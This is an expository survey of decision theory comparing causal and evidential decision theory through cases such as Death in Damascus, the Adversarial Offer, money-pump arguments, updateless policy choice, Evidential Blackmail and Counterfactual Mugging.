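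Meacham's objection defeats the Binding Principle as a general rule but doesn't settle the disagreement about Eve. His proposal keeps her in the Garden by requiring her, at some point, to refuse a piece she would be better off taking, given everything else she is going to do. Arntzenius and colleagues would call that refusal irrational. They have to accept that rational choices can lead to a disaster the agent foresees, and Meacham has to accept that a rational agent can turn down something that would certainly make it better off.

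### Advice that changes when control is lost

Burgess and Joyce defend CDT without relying on binding. They argue that CDT gives different advice at different times because the agent's influence changes. Its advice to become a one-boxer before the prediction and to take both boxes afterwards follows from the same instruction to choose the act with the best effects. Similarly, someone who recommends locking a car before a thief arrives, but sees no point in locking it after the thief has driven it away, has not changed standards.

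The copy game fits this account. The rewrite at time 1 causes two agents to cooperate and the rewrite at time 3 causes only one to do so, so they are different acts even though the new program is the same. A causal decision theorist can therefore admit that CDT is not self-recommending but deny that it contradicts itself, because CDT evaluates every act by the same standard and one of the acts it favours is giving up CDT.

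This defence assumes that causal influence is the only kind of dependence that matters to a choice. Soares and Fallenstein dispute that, since the two agents at time 3 cannot choose differently from each other. It is a separate question whether a theory of rational choice has to recommend itself. A programmer who accepts everything Burgess and Joyce say still has to decide which decision theory to program. If other agents may later read the program or run copies of it, the programmer is in the position of the agent at time 1, and CDT recommends programming a different theory.

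## Checking for regret and for avoidable losses

CDT can cause problems even for an agent that never gets a chance to change its program. In some decisions, the agent stops wanting to follow CDT's advice as soon as it has accepted that advice. In others, CDT leads the agent to pay money it could have kept.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced decision theorists to the standard example. A man meets Death in the market at Damascus, and Death tells him that they have an appointment tomorrow. Death wrote the city in an appointment book weeks ago, and the book is never wrong about where a person will be. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will live only if he avoids the city in the book.

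Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, gives living a utility of 100 and dying a utility of 0:

| | The book says Damascus | The book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 100 | 0 |

The man cannot alter the book, so CDT evaluates his options using his present credences. If his credence that the book says Aleppo is *p*, staying is worth 100*p* and fleeing is worth 100(1 − *p*). Death's surprise suggests the appointment is elsewhere, so let *p* start at 0.8. Staying is then worth 80 and fleeing 20, so he decides to stay. But if he is going to stay, the book must say Damascus, so *p* falls to 0. Now fleeing is worth 100 and staying is worth nothing. If he decides to flee instead, *p* rises to 1 and staying is worth 100.

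An EDT agent is indifferent between the two acts, so it doesn't go back and forth like this. Given either act, Death is certain to be waiting, so both have value 0 under EDT.

Neither of the man's acts is ratifiable. Let Uₐ(*b*) be the value that CDT assigns to act *b*, using the credences the agent would have after learning that it was going to do *a*. Then *a* is ratifiable if Uₐ(*a*) is at least as high as Uₐ(*b*) for every available *b*. When *a* is staying, Uₐ is 0 for staying and 100 for fleeing. The notation comes from Gallow, who points out in *Escaping the Cycle* that in some decisions each act looks better than the other once the agent has chosen it, so both are ratifiable. A rule of choosing the ratifiable act can therefore give no answer or more than one.

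### What a coin changes

Suppose the man can toss a fair coin to decide where to go, and Death cannot foresee how it will land. Philosophers call deciding this way a mixed act. If he is sure he will use the coin and has no reason to think either city is more likely to be in the book, then *p* is 0.5. Staying, fleeing and tossing the coin are each worth 50, so tossing the coin is ratifiable.

The coin gives him a ratifiable option, but neither city becomes ratifiable, and CDT never ranks the coin above both cities. All three options tie when *p* is 0.5, and at any other value going straight to the less likely city is better than using the coin. Solomon reports that Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, thinks the man should obviously use the coin and even pay for it. This follows from EDT, which values the coin at 50 and each city at 0.

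Solomon defends indifference. The man's chance of dying in Aleppo is either 0 or 1, depending on the book, and tossing the coin would make his chance of dying a half. That helps him if Death is in Aleppo and hurts him if Death is not, and he cannot tell which. But this defence works only while the man is undecided. Once he has set out for Aleppo, he should be certain that Death is there and wish he had tossed the coin.

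The coin also has to be unpredictable. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that people who offer mixed acts as a cure for instability often miscalculate what those acts are worth. Suppose two brothers, Tom and Tim, are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. An even-money bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. But a bettor who must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog, is certain to lose. The combined bet isn't worth the average of its parts, because Tom's species, which determines the bet, is correlated with the result.

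The same happens in Damascus if the book lists the city the coin will send the man to. Tossing the coin then means certain death and is worth 0, while going straight to either city is worth 50 when *p* is 0.5. He would prefer either city to the coin, so the coin is not ratifiable after all.

### Two kinds of foreseeable regret

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposed that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions, and argued that both standard theories break this rule. He distinguished two kinds of regret, so the theories break it in different ways.

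One kind concerns new information. Arntzenius states a principle that he calls Desire Reflection:

desirability of *X* now = the agent's present expectation of the desirability of *X* later

The principle allows tastes to change, so someone may prefer the taste of bananas today and oranges tomorrow. But it forbids preferring today to have a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning one will prefer an orange for that same lunch. A merchant might charge such a person once to change the order and again to change it back.

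Arntzenius needs only a weaker form of the principle, which says that receiving evidence should not by itself lead to violations of it. Suppose a friend who has the same values and initial beliefs as you learns something he isn't allowed to tell you, then advises you how to act. You should surely follow his advice, and Arntzenius thinks you should trust your better-informed future self in the same way.

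EDT violates even the weaker principle. In one version of Newcomb's problem, Mary may take box A alone or take both A and box B. Box B holds $1. Box A holds $10 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time predicted that she would take only A, and nothing otherwise. Under EDT, taking A alone is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9 and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2, so EDT recommends A alone. Mary types her choice into a computer and sees what is in the boxes before anyone acts on it. Whatever she sees, taking both then looks $1 better than taking A alone, and she knew beforehand that it would.

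An EDT agent will even pay to avoid information. In an example from Gallow, the agent plays on behalf of an orphan called Oliver and must take one of two boxes. If a 90% reliable predictor expected the agent to take the first box, the first holds $100 and the second $110. Otherwise the first is empty and the second holds $10. EDT values the first box at $90 and the second at $20. Oliver can see inside both and always asks for the second, because it always holds $10 more. If the agent lets him say what he sees, it will take the second box, so it values listening at $20. If it doesn't listen, it will take the first, which it values at $90. It will therefore give up $60 of Oliver's money to stop him from telling it what he sees.

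CDT satisfies the principle as long as each possible state of the world, together with an act, determines the outcome. Information can then change only the agent's credences about which state is actual. Let *q* be Mary's current credence that box A holds the $10. CDT values taking A at 10*q* and taking both at 10*q* + 1. If she looks in the box, her credence will become 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore *q*, and the expected value of each act after she looks is the same as its value now.

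The charge against EDT depends on comparing the present value with an average of future values. *Desire Reflection* considers a differently worded principle, that the present desirability of an act, given that its later desirability will be *x*, should be *x*. It sketches a proof that this follows from the corresponding principle about beliefs. Mary satisfies this principle. Given that she will see $10 in box A, she already values taking both boxes at $11, as she will when she sees it. Her trouble arises because her act is evidence about what she will see.

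### Egan's cases and deliberation

The other kind of regret comes from learning what one has decided, as it does for the man in Damascus. Andy Egan published several such cases in 2007 as counterexamples to CDT. In the best known, pushing a button will kill every psychopath. In Arntzenius's version, pushing it is worth 10 to Johnny if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, because then he dies too. Not pushing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01. It would rise to 0.9 if he learned that he was going to push, and fall to 0 if he learned that he was not.

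Before Johnny decides, CDT assigns pushing a value of 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so it recommends pushing. Once he is sure that he will push, the value of pushing falls to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. If he decides against it, he becomes certain that he is not a psychopath, and the value of pushing is 10. Egan judged that Johnny should not push, and many people agree.

CDT satisfies Desire Reflection even here. For Johnny's credences to be consistent, his credence that he will push must be 1/90, since 0.9 × 1/90 = 0.01. Finding out what he will do would change the value of pushing to −89 with probability 1/90 and to 10 with probability 89/90. The average of these values, weighted by probability, is 8.9, the same as the current value of pushing. Desire Reflection constrains only this average, so it allows a decision that Johnny will regret whichever option he chooses. Plommer warns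 against confusing Arntzenius's two complaints. Calling a theory free of regret means little without saying what the agent has learned when the regret begins.

Arntzenius and James Joyce both answer Egan with a model of deliberation that Brian Skyrms developed. Solomon sets it out as a loop:

1. Calculate the expected utility of every act from current credences.
2. Become somewhat more confident of doing the act that looks best.
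3. Adjust the credences about the world to fit.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

Johnny starts almost sure that he won't push. Pushing looks good, so his credence that he will push goes up, and with it his credence that he is a psychopath. If his credence in pushing reaches 0.05, pushing is still worth about 5. At 0.2 it is worth about −10, and he becomes less inclined to push. His credence in pushing settles at about 0.10 and his credence in being a psychopath at 1/11, where pushing and not pushing are both worth 0.

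Arntzenius holds that a rational agent arrives at these final credences. He treats a mixed decision as a state of belief about one's own acts, so Johnny doesn't need to flip a coin. He admits that this is odd, because decision theory then evaluates the agent's credences but doesn't determine which act is rational.

Joyce still evaluates acts. According to *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023), Joyce requires an agent to choose only when fully informed, so the agent must first take in what its own inclinations reveal. When that process ends in a tie, either act is permissible. Johnny may then push, even though he will regret it as soon as he is sure he will push. His regret doesn't show that he chose badly, because it rests on evidence he could get only by deciding.

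This answers the worry that a CDT agent would never stop changing its mind. But it will not satisfy someone who shares Egan's intuition, because it still permits Johnny to push. If people like Johnny pushed as often as their final credences suggest, about one time in ten, their average result would be about −9, compared with 0 if they never pushed.

Solomon suggests that the intuition against pushing the button comes from aversion to risk, and that a causal decision theorist can accommodate it with Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory. If dying is worth −1000, surviving in a world without psychopaths is worth 100, and Paul, the man at the button, has credence 0.95 that he is not a psychopath, then pushing has a value of 45 under ordinary CDT. With the risk function R(*p*) = *p*², the value is −1000 + 1100 × 0.95² = −7.25, so Paul doesn't push. But Pettigrew found that this risk function fails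 his version of the self-recommendation test. Risk weighting also can't help in Damascus, where both cities carry the same risk.

Some defenders of CDT treat its sensitivity to the agent's own deliberation as an advantage. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, calls this sensitivity decision dependence and uses it to answer a dilemma Adam Elga posed for CDT in a deterministic world.

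### The Adversarial Offer

Decision instability can also cost an agent money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller with two boxes, B1 and B2, priced at $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do, and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The seller can predict the output of any random device the buyer has.

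| The seller predicted | In B1 | In B2 |
|---|---|---|
| the buyer takes B1 | $0 | $3 |
| the buyer takes B2 | $3 | $0 |
| the buyer takes neither | $3 | $3 |

Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the buyer's credences in these three predictions. The credence that B1 holds money is *p*₀ + *p*₂, and for B2 it is *p*₀ + *p*₁. The three credences add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + *p*₀, and at least one of the boxes must have a probability of one half or more of holding money. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Declining is worth $0, so a CDT buyer buys a box whatever it believes about the prediction.

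However, the box it buys holds money only if the seller was wrong. The buyer's true average result is therefore 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of $0.25 to the seller. The buyer will agree with this figure as soon as it has paid. An EDT buyer uses this figure when deciding whether to buy, so it declines.

The usual defence of two-boxing, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, is less convincing here because any buyer can decline and lose nothing. A causal decision theorist can still reply that when someone declines, both boxes probably contain $3, so they could have made $2 by buying either one. This is true, but a buyer that reliably follows CDT will seldom find both boxes full, because the seller expects it to buy.

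The loss so far is only an average, and how to calculate averages is part of the dispute between CDT and EDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. The buyer knows all of this but cannot commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

On Monday, a CDT buyer predicts its own purchase as an outside observer would. It expects to buy one of the boxes, which will probably be empty, for an expected loss of $0.25. It therefore pays $0.20 to avoid the purchase. This guarantees a loss of $0.20, whereas it would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. A Dutch book is a set of deals that guarantees a loss even though the agent accepts each deal by its own standard.

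Burgess and Joyce defend CDT by arguing that its advice changes because the agent's influence changes. That defence doesn't work here, because the buyer can't affect what is in the boxes on either Monday or Tuesday. The only difference is that the buyer predicts the purchase as a future event on Monday and evaluates it as an act, by intervention, on Tuesday.

Oesterheld and Conitzer attribute the problem to the buyer's use of CDT on Tuesday. A buyer that used EDT on Monday and knew it would use CDT on Tuesday would also pay the $0.20. A version of CDT that chooses a whole policy in advance would refuse to pay on Monday, but it would still buy a box if the sale were its only decision.

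### Replies on behalf of CDT

The seller can profit even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability ½ + ε about which box the buyer will take, she can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box she expects the buyer to leave. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and uses $2.10. A CDT agent still values at least one of the boxes at $0.05 or more above its price, and she makes about $0.05 per sale on average. People are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human opponents and won 61% more often than it lost. The objection that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough would also imply that no deterministic program can follow CDT, because anyone who has such a program's source code can predict it entirely.

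A buyer with an unpredictable coin could do better by tossing it to choose a box. It would then find money at least half the time and make $0.50 or more on average. But CDT never requires the toss, because the coin is at best as good as the better of the two boxes. If the seller adds a cent to B1, there may be no tie for the coin to break. The coin also protects the buyer only if the seller cannot detect its use, since otherwise she can empty both boxes whenever the buyer tosses it. Tossing it then causes a loss, so CDT rejects it, and the buyer picks a box without it as before.

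Defenders could also say that such cases are irrelevant, just as a car's performance underwater is irrelevant to whether it is a good car. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that these cases closely resemble Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. Their seller also makes a profit, which gives her a reason to create the situation. The defenders' argument may be good enough for a person who never expects to meet such a seller, but someone writing a program that strangers may read can't rely on it.

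Ratificationists hold that an agent should choose only ratifiable acts, but none of the three acts here is ratifiable. If the buyer is sure of taking B1, then B1 is worth −$0.25 to it and B2 is worth at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25. If it is sure of declining, each box is worth at least $1.25. An unpredictable coin toss would be ratifiable, but the seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she expects a toss. A buyer that is sure of tossing the coin would then rather buy nothing.

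Imprecise probabilities are more promising. The buyer could have a set of probability distributions instead of just one, including one on which B1 is probably empty and another on which B2 probably is. It then judges each act by the distribution on which that act does worst. Each box looks like a bad purchase, so the buyer declines on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday. In Newcomb's problem it still takes both boxes, because doing so is better by $1,000 on every distribution.

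Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this one of the more promising changes to CDT, but a buyer that is sure it will decline should conclude that the seller probably foresaw this and filled both boxes. If the buyer applies the 75% figure to its own choice, each box is worth at least $1.25 under every distribution in the set, and it will want to buy one after all. So this change protects the buyer's money only if the buyer's own decision doesn't narrow the set.

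Risk aversion gives a similar partial escape. In Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's Frustrater problem, an agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor puts the $100 in the box it expects the agent not to take, or $50 in each if it expects the agent to take the envelope. The two boxes' values always average $50 under CDT, so a CDT agent never takes the envelope. Solomon shows that an agent with the risk function R(*p*) = *p*² can take it. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, such an agent is about 85% confident after deliberating that it will take the envelope.

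The same risk function has much less effect on a buyer facing Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller. Buying a box that holds money with probability *p* is worth −1 + 3*p*², which is positive when *p* is above about 0.58. If the seller's mistakes are split equally between the other two predictions, deliberation ends with the buyer only about 5% confident of declining, because the more confident it becomes, the more likely both boxes are to be full. The buyer would need to be considerably more risk-averse to decline most of the time.

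The remaining reply is to accept the loss, as Gallow does for a problem that involves no instability when the agent pays. There are three free boxes, A, B and C, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time. If the prediction is A, box B contains $100 and box C contains a bill for $100. If it is B, box C contains the $100 and box A the bill. If it is C, box A contains the $100 and box B the bill.

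The agent names a box, say A. An assistant then removes C and offers to switch the agent's choice to B for $60. Under CDT, B is now worth $70 more than A, however confident the agent is that it will choose either one, so the agent pays. If it had named B first, the assistant would have offered C on the same terms, and if it had named C, the assistant would have offered A. The box the agent ends up with is worth nothing on average, so it loses $60 on average. It could have had that box for free by naming it at the start and refusing to switch. Many revised versions of CDT that deal with instability still recommend paying, because B is better than A whichever of them the agent expects to choose.

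Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act rationally ruin a shared resource. Here the parties are the same agent at two different times, and neither can bind the other. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne reached the same conclusion about Eve and the apple, and it has the same drawback here. Gallow adds that following EDT can be expensive too. For example, an agent who follows it pays $60 to keep Oliver quiet.

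In another such case, from Arntzenius, Mary bets repeatedly on baseball games that the Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. Either way, the Red Sox bet looks better, because it pays more if she is going to win and loses less if she is going to lose. An EDT agent in her position therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of $0.70 per game, while a CDT agent bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $0.70.

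Accepting the loss is a consistent position, and nothing Oesterheld and Conitzer say refutes it. But it is of little use to a designer, because the designer's program would still lose the money.

### Losing through a pair of bets

A more general argument is meant to show that an agent can be made to lose money whenever its causal and conditional expectations differ. For example, an agent in Newcomb's problem might be 10% confident that it will one-box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the agent's credence that box B is full is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108. One-boxing is worth $108,000 by the causal calculation and $990,000 by the conditional one.

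Just before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers to sell it a contract for $2,000. The contract is void if the agent two-boxes. If the agent one-boxes, the bookmaker pays it the contents of box B minus $108,000, and the agent owes the difference if the result is negative. The agent doesn't yet know what it will do, so it uses its credences to value the contract at 0.1 × ($990,000 − $108,000) = $88,200, and buys it.

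As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $1,000. The contract is void if the agent two-boxes. If it one-boxes, the agent, following CDT, expects the box to contain $108,000 on average, so the contract is worth nothing in that case either. The agent therefore sells, and has a net loss of $1,000 whether it one-boxes or two-boxes.

The method works for any act *a* for which P(*a*) is above zero and E(U | do(*a*)) differs from E(U | *a*), where E(U) is the agent's expected utility. If E(U | do(*a*)) is higher, the bookmaker reverses the direction of the payment. The bookmaker needs to know only P(*a*) and the two expectations, all of which the agent also knows. The argument applies to any theory that evaluates acts by counterfactuals whose expectations differ from the conditional ones, even if those counterfactuals don't involve physical causation.

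The argument also assumes that the contract does not change what the agent is likely to do, that the agent learns nothing between the two offers, and that it does not foresee the second offer. An agent that knew it would sell the contract back at a loss would not buy it. Oesterheld and Conitzer noticed the same weakness in a plan to sell a box and then charge the buyer to return it, so they put their extra offer on Monday, before the sale. Their buyer knows all the rules and pays anyway, which makes their argument harder to rebut, although it applies to fewer situations.

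The bookmaker also can't exploit an agent that is certain it will two-box. The agent gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so the contract is worthless to it, and its causal and conditional expectations for two-boxing are equal. The argument also doesn't clearly work if the agent's 10% is its probability of one-boxing by a slip of the hand. The contract would then pay off only when a slip overrode the agent's choice, and an agent that understood this would not sell it cheaply because it had chosen to two-box. The argument therefore applies only to agents that are really unsure what they will choose. They should make their causal and conditional expectations agree, which doesn't by itself require them to adopt EDT.

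An agent could reach that agreement and still two-box if deliberation changed its conditional expectations. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey thought deliberation would do this, because an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires should learn nothing more about the prediction from its act. Skyrms found that this doesn't always happen. In his model, the agent grows more confident that it will perform whichever act EDT currently favours, and the act becomes weaker evidence about the prediction as the agent approaches certainty. An undecided agent moves towards one-boxing until the evidence is so weak that both acts have the same value, and then stays there.

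Huttegger drops one of Skyrms's assumptions and describes models in which deliberation leads an EDT agent to two-box. In these models, EDT and CDT disagree only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out its choices. This result helps less against the seller of the two boxes. If her predictions remain 75% accurate however the buyer deliberates, and the buyer knows this, then buying a box is still evidence that it is empty, and CDT still recommends buying.

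## Choosing between evaluating acts and evaluating policies

An agent that follows CDT or EDT updates its credences on what it has observed and then compares the acts open to it. A designer could instead have the agent compare policies before it observes anything, where a policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. The agent would then perform the act that the best policy assigns to what it observes.

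Usually the order makes no difference. Write π for a policy and π(*x*) for the act it assigns to observation *x*. If nobody predicts the agent, the expected utility of a policy is

EU(π) = Σₓ P(*x*) × EU(π(*x*), given *x*)

Each observation has its own term in this sum, so the agent gets the highest total by choosing, for each *x*, the act that is best given *x*. An agent that updates does the same.

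A predictor can prevent the sum from splitting up in this way. In Counterfactual Blackmail, P(virus released) depends on π(virus released), so agents that choose a policy beforehand refuse to pay, unlike agents that follow CDT or EDT act by act. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that chooses policies can always pick the policy of acting as if it had updated, so by its own starting credences it never does worse than an updating agent, while an updating agent cannot always imitate the best policy.

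### Meacham's rule

Meacham's proposal, that agents should do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do, is a rule for choosing policies. He calls it committal decision theory in the preprint and cohesive decision theory in the published paper. It scores a strategy *s* by

CoEU(*s*) = Σᵢ *ic*(*w*ᵢ : *s*) × *iu*(*w*ᵢ)

Here the *w*ᵢ are the ways the world might be, *iu* is the agent's initial utility function, and *ic*(*w*ᵢ : *s*) is its initial credence in *w*ᵢ on the supposition that it follows *s*. The supposition can be evidential or causal, so the rule has one version for evidential decision theory and one for causal decision theory. The agent performs the act that the highest-scoring strategy assigns to its present decision problem.

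The ranking of strategies stays fixed, but the agent still uses what it learns. A strategy takes the agent's current credences as an input, so it can prescribe one act if the agent has seen rain and another if it has seen sun.

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen had already argued for judging an agent's choices by its plans. McClennen called sticking to a plan resolute choice. Meacham distinguishes his rule from theirs by saying that his agent need not have made a plan or had the willpower to keep one. It can work out the best strategy for the first time in the middle of the problem.

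He illustrates the rule's benefit with a longer version of Death in Damascus, adapted from Reed Richter. A man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still in the desert. The man is thirsty and wants to arrive soon. If he follows CDT, each step towards one city makes him more confident that Death is waiting there, so he keeps turning back, wanders for four hours, and then hurries to whichever city is closer. An agent that ranks whole strategies sees that walking straight to either city is better than wandering, so it picks one and walks there.

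Some readers asked Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by its initial credences when it now has better ones. He replies that they are assuming a reasonable act is one that maximizes expected utility by current credences, which is the point in dispute. He thinks we should judge the rule by its verdicts, and he admits that some of them are odd. Under the rule, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at the bar should go, even though she will probably drink. This is because the formula scores "go and don't drink" on the supposition that she carries out all of it, which should worry a designer whose program might malfunction.

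Meacham suggests that "initial credences" could mean the agent's first actual credences, the credences it ought to have with no evidence, or those of an ideal agent in its position. He also gives a variant that uses the agent's current utilities and averages over what it now thinks its initial credences might have been.

### The updateless agent

The computer engineer Wei Dai reached a similar idea by asking how to program an artificial agent. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The programmer gives S a list of programs that might be the universe it is in, and a utility function over the ways those programs might run. For each possible Y, S estimates how the listed programs would run if it returned Y on input X, and it returns the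 output with the highest expected utility. People now call this updateless decision theory (UDT).

When its input rules out a universe, S never sets that universe's probability to zero for that reason. If no copy of S in some universe ever receives X, and nothing there depends on what S would do with X, then that universe adds the same amount to every output's score and does not affect which output S chooses.

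Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to show that an agent of this kind can still behave like one that learns. Before each draw, S must state the probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The best policy is to answer 5/10 at the start, then 4/9 if the first ball was red or 5/9 if it was white. S finds these answers by working out which response to each history earns the highest average score, and they match those of a Bayesian who updates on each draw.

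The 2009 version chooses an output for one input at a time, which causes trouble when copies of the agent with different inputs have to coordinate. Suppose two copies see the numbers 1 and 2, and both win a prize if one says A and the other says B. Each copy's best answer depends on what the other will say, and choosing outputs singly does not settle that. Dai later had the agent choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as

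EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

where *f* is a mapping, the sum runs over the possible histories *E*, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the best mapping without looking at its input and then applies it. Both copies find "A on 1, B on 2", or its mirror image if they break ties that way, and they win.

UDT also treats the choice as the output of an algorithm that may run in several places. An agent could choose policies without treating its choice this way.

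### Evidential Blackmail

Evaluating policies also corrects EDT in a case where CDT already gives good advice. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem, an artificial agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can perfectly predict the agent finds out whether there is a scandal, then sends a message demanding $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this without revealing which situation holds.

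An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. The results of each policy, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | no message: −150 | message: −100 | −100.2 |
| Would refuse | message: −150 | no message: 0 | −0.6 |

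Paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. It correlates with good news only because of the researcher's rule for deciding when to write. Before the message arrives, the probability of a scandal is 0.4% whatever the agent's policy, so an EDT agent that evaluates policies refuses and saves $99.6 million on average. A CDT agent refuses without considering policies, because paying leaves it $100 million poorer whether or not there is a scandal.

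### Counterfactual mugging

In the blackmail problems, an agent with the better policy either never receives the demand or keeps its money when it does. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case where the best policy requires the agent to hand over money and get nothing in return. An honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the game and asks for the $100. The agent had never heard of the game before and will never meet Omega again.

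Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After tails, paying is worth −$100 under both CDT and EDT, but an agent that chooses policies by its credences before the toss still pays. Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so the agent cannot justify paying by supposing that a copy in another branch of a quantum universe receives the $10,000.

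Refusing to pay looks worse in a symmetric variant. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent with a policy of always paying gains $9,900 for certain. A CDT agent keeps its $100 each time and never gets the $10,000, because paying after heads does not cause it to be an agent that would have paid after tails. An EDT agent may do better, since it can take its paying after heads as evidence that it would have paid after tails. This variant doesn't settle whether to pay in Nesov's original case, where the agent knows it has lost the coin toss.

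Part of the disagreement may be about values. Dai's utility function ranks the histories of whole universes and has no separate term for what happens to "me, here, after tails". Most people seem to care especially about the person they find themselves to be, and they may refuse to pay Omega for that reason. A designer can build an artificial agent without this special concern, so the intuition that one should refuse is weaker evidence about how to build one.

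Even an agent that is happy to judge from before the toss needs to know what it believed then. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *not* have paid Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Then the policies are worth:

Pay Omega: (1 − *p*) × $4,950

Refuse Omega: *p* × $10,000

Paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Another commenter objected that once Omega has appeared, the chance of having met No-mega instead is practically zero. That is true, but an updateless agent does not use that fact when it ranks policies. If it assigned No-mega a prior probability of one half, it should refuse to pay Omega even after Omega has appeared.

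### Where the policy begins

Choosing a policy instead of an act makes no difference when the agent has nothing to observe. In the single-step Adversarial Offer, where a seller puts money in the boxes she expects the buyer not to buy, each policy consists of one act, so a CDT buyer still buys a box. Choosing policies also doesn't protect a CDT agent in Retro Blackmail, because the researcher reads code that was fixed before the agent could choose anything.

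In the two-step version, a buyer that compares policies on Monday refuses to pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's sale, and Oesterheld and Conitzer count this as escaping the Dutch book. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the policy of buying the more promising box has a causal expected value of at least $0.50. The buyer follows that policy and loses $0.25 on average, more than the $0.20 it refused to pay. If it had ranked policies from a standpoint before Sunday, when its policy could still influence the prediction, it would have bought neither box and avoided the loss.

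A theory that evaluates policies must therefore specify the point in time from which it evaluates them. One natural proposal is the moment before the first decision in the problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer test this proposal with an example in which an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday, a predictor scans the agent's brain, and on Saturday the agent faces Newcomb's problem, with a prediction based on Friday's scan. Because the first decision comes before the scan, an agent that uses causal decision theory to choose its policy adopts one-boxing and takes one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint, its first decision is on Saturday and it takes both boxes. But the offer of a peppermint two days earlier should not affect whether the agent gives up a sure $1,000.

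Such an agent violates what McClennen calls separability, which requires that the right choice in a situation not depend on which decisions came before it. Any policy view gives up separability to some extent, but the peppermint example shows a dependence that even supporters of evaluating policies would find hard to defend. In another variant, the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory, decides on Monday whether to cancel the sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't see what a policy version of CDT should recommend to the couple, since neither spouse makes both decisions.

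Meacham's rule avoids the peppermint problem because it always starts from the agent's initial credences. In its causal version, however, the agent takes both boxes if the predictor made the forecast before the agent existed. In the evidential version, the agent takes one box regardless of when the predictor made the forecast, so long as the initial credences include no evidence about the forecast's result. The drawback is that the evidential version relies entirely on a prior that someone has to supply.

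### Bomb

The best-known objection to following a policy regardless of what one sees comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He aims it at Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, but it applies to updateless agents generally. In his example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb that will certainly burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and the agent can see the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

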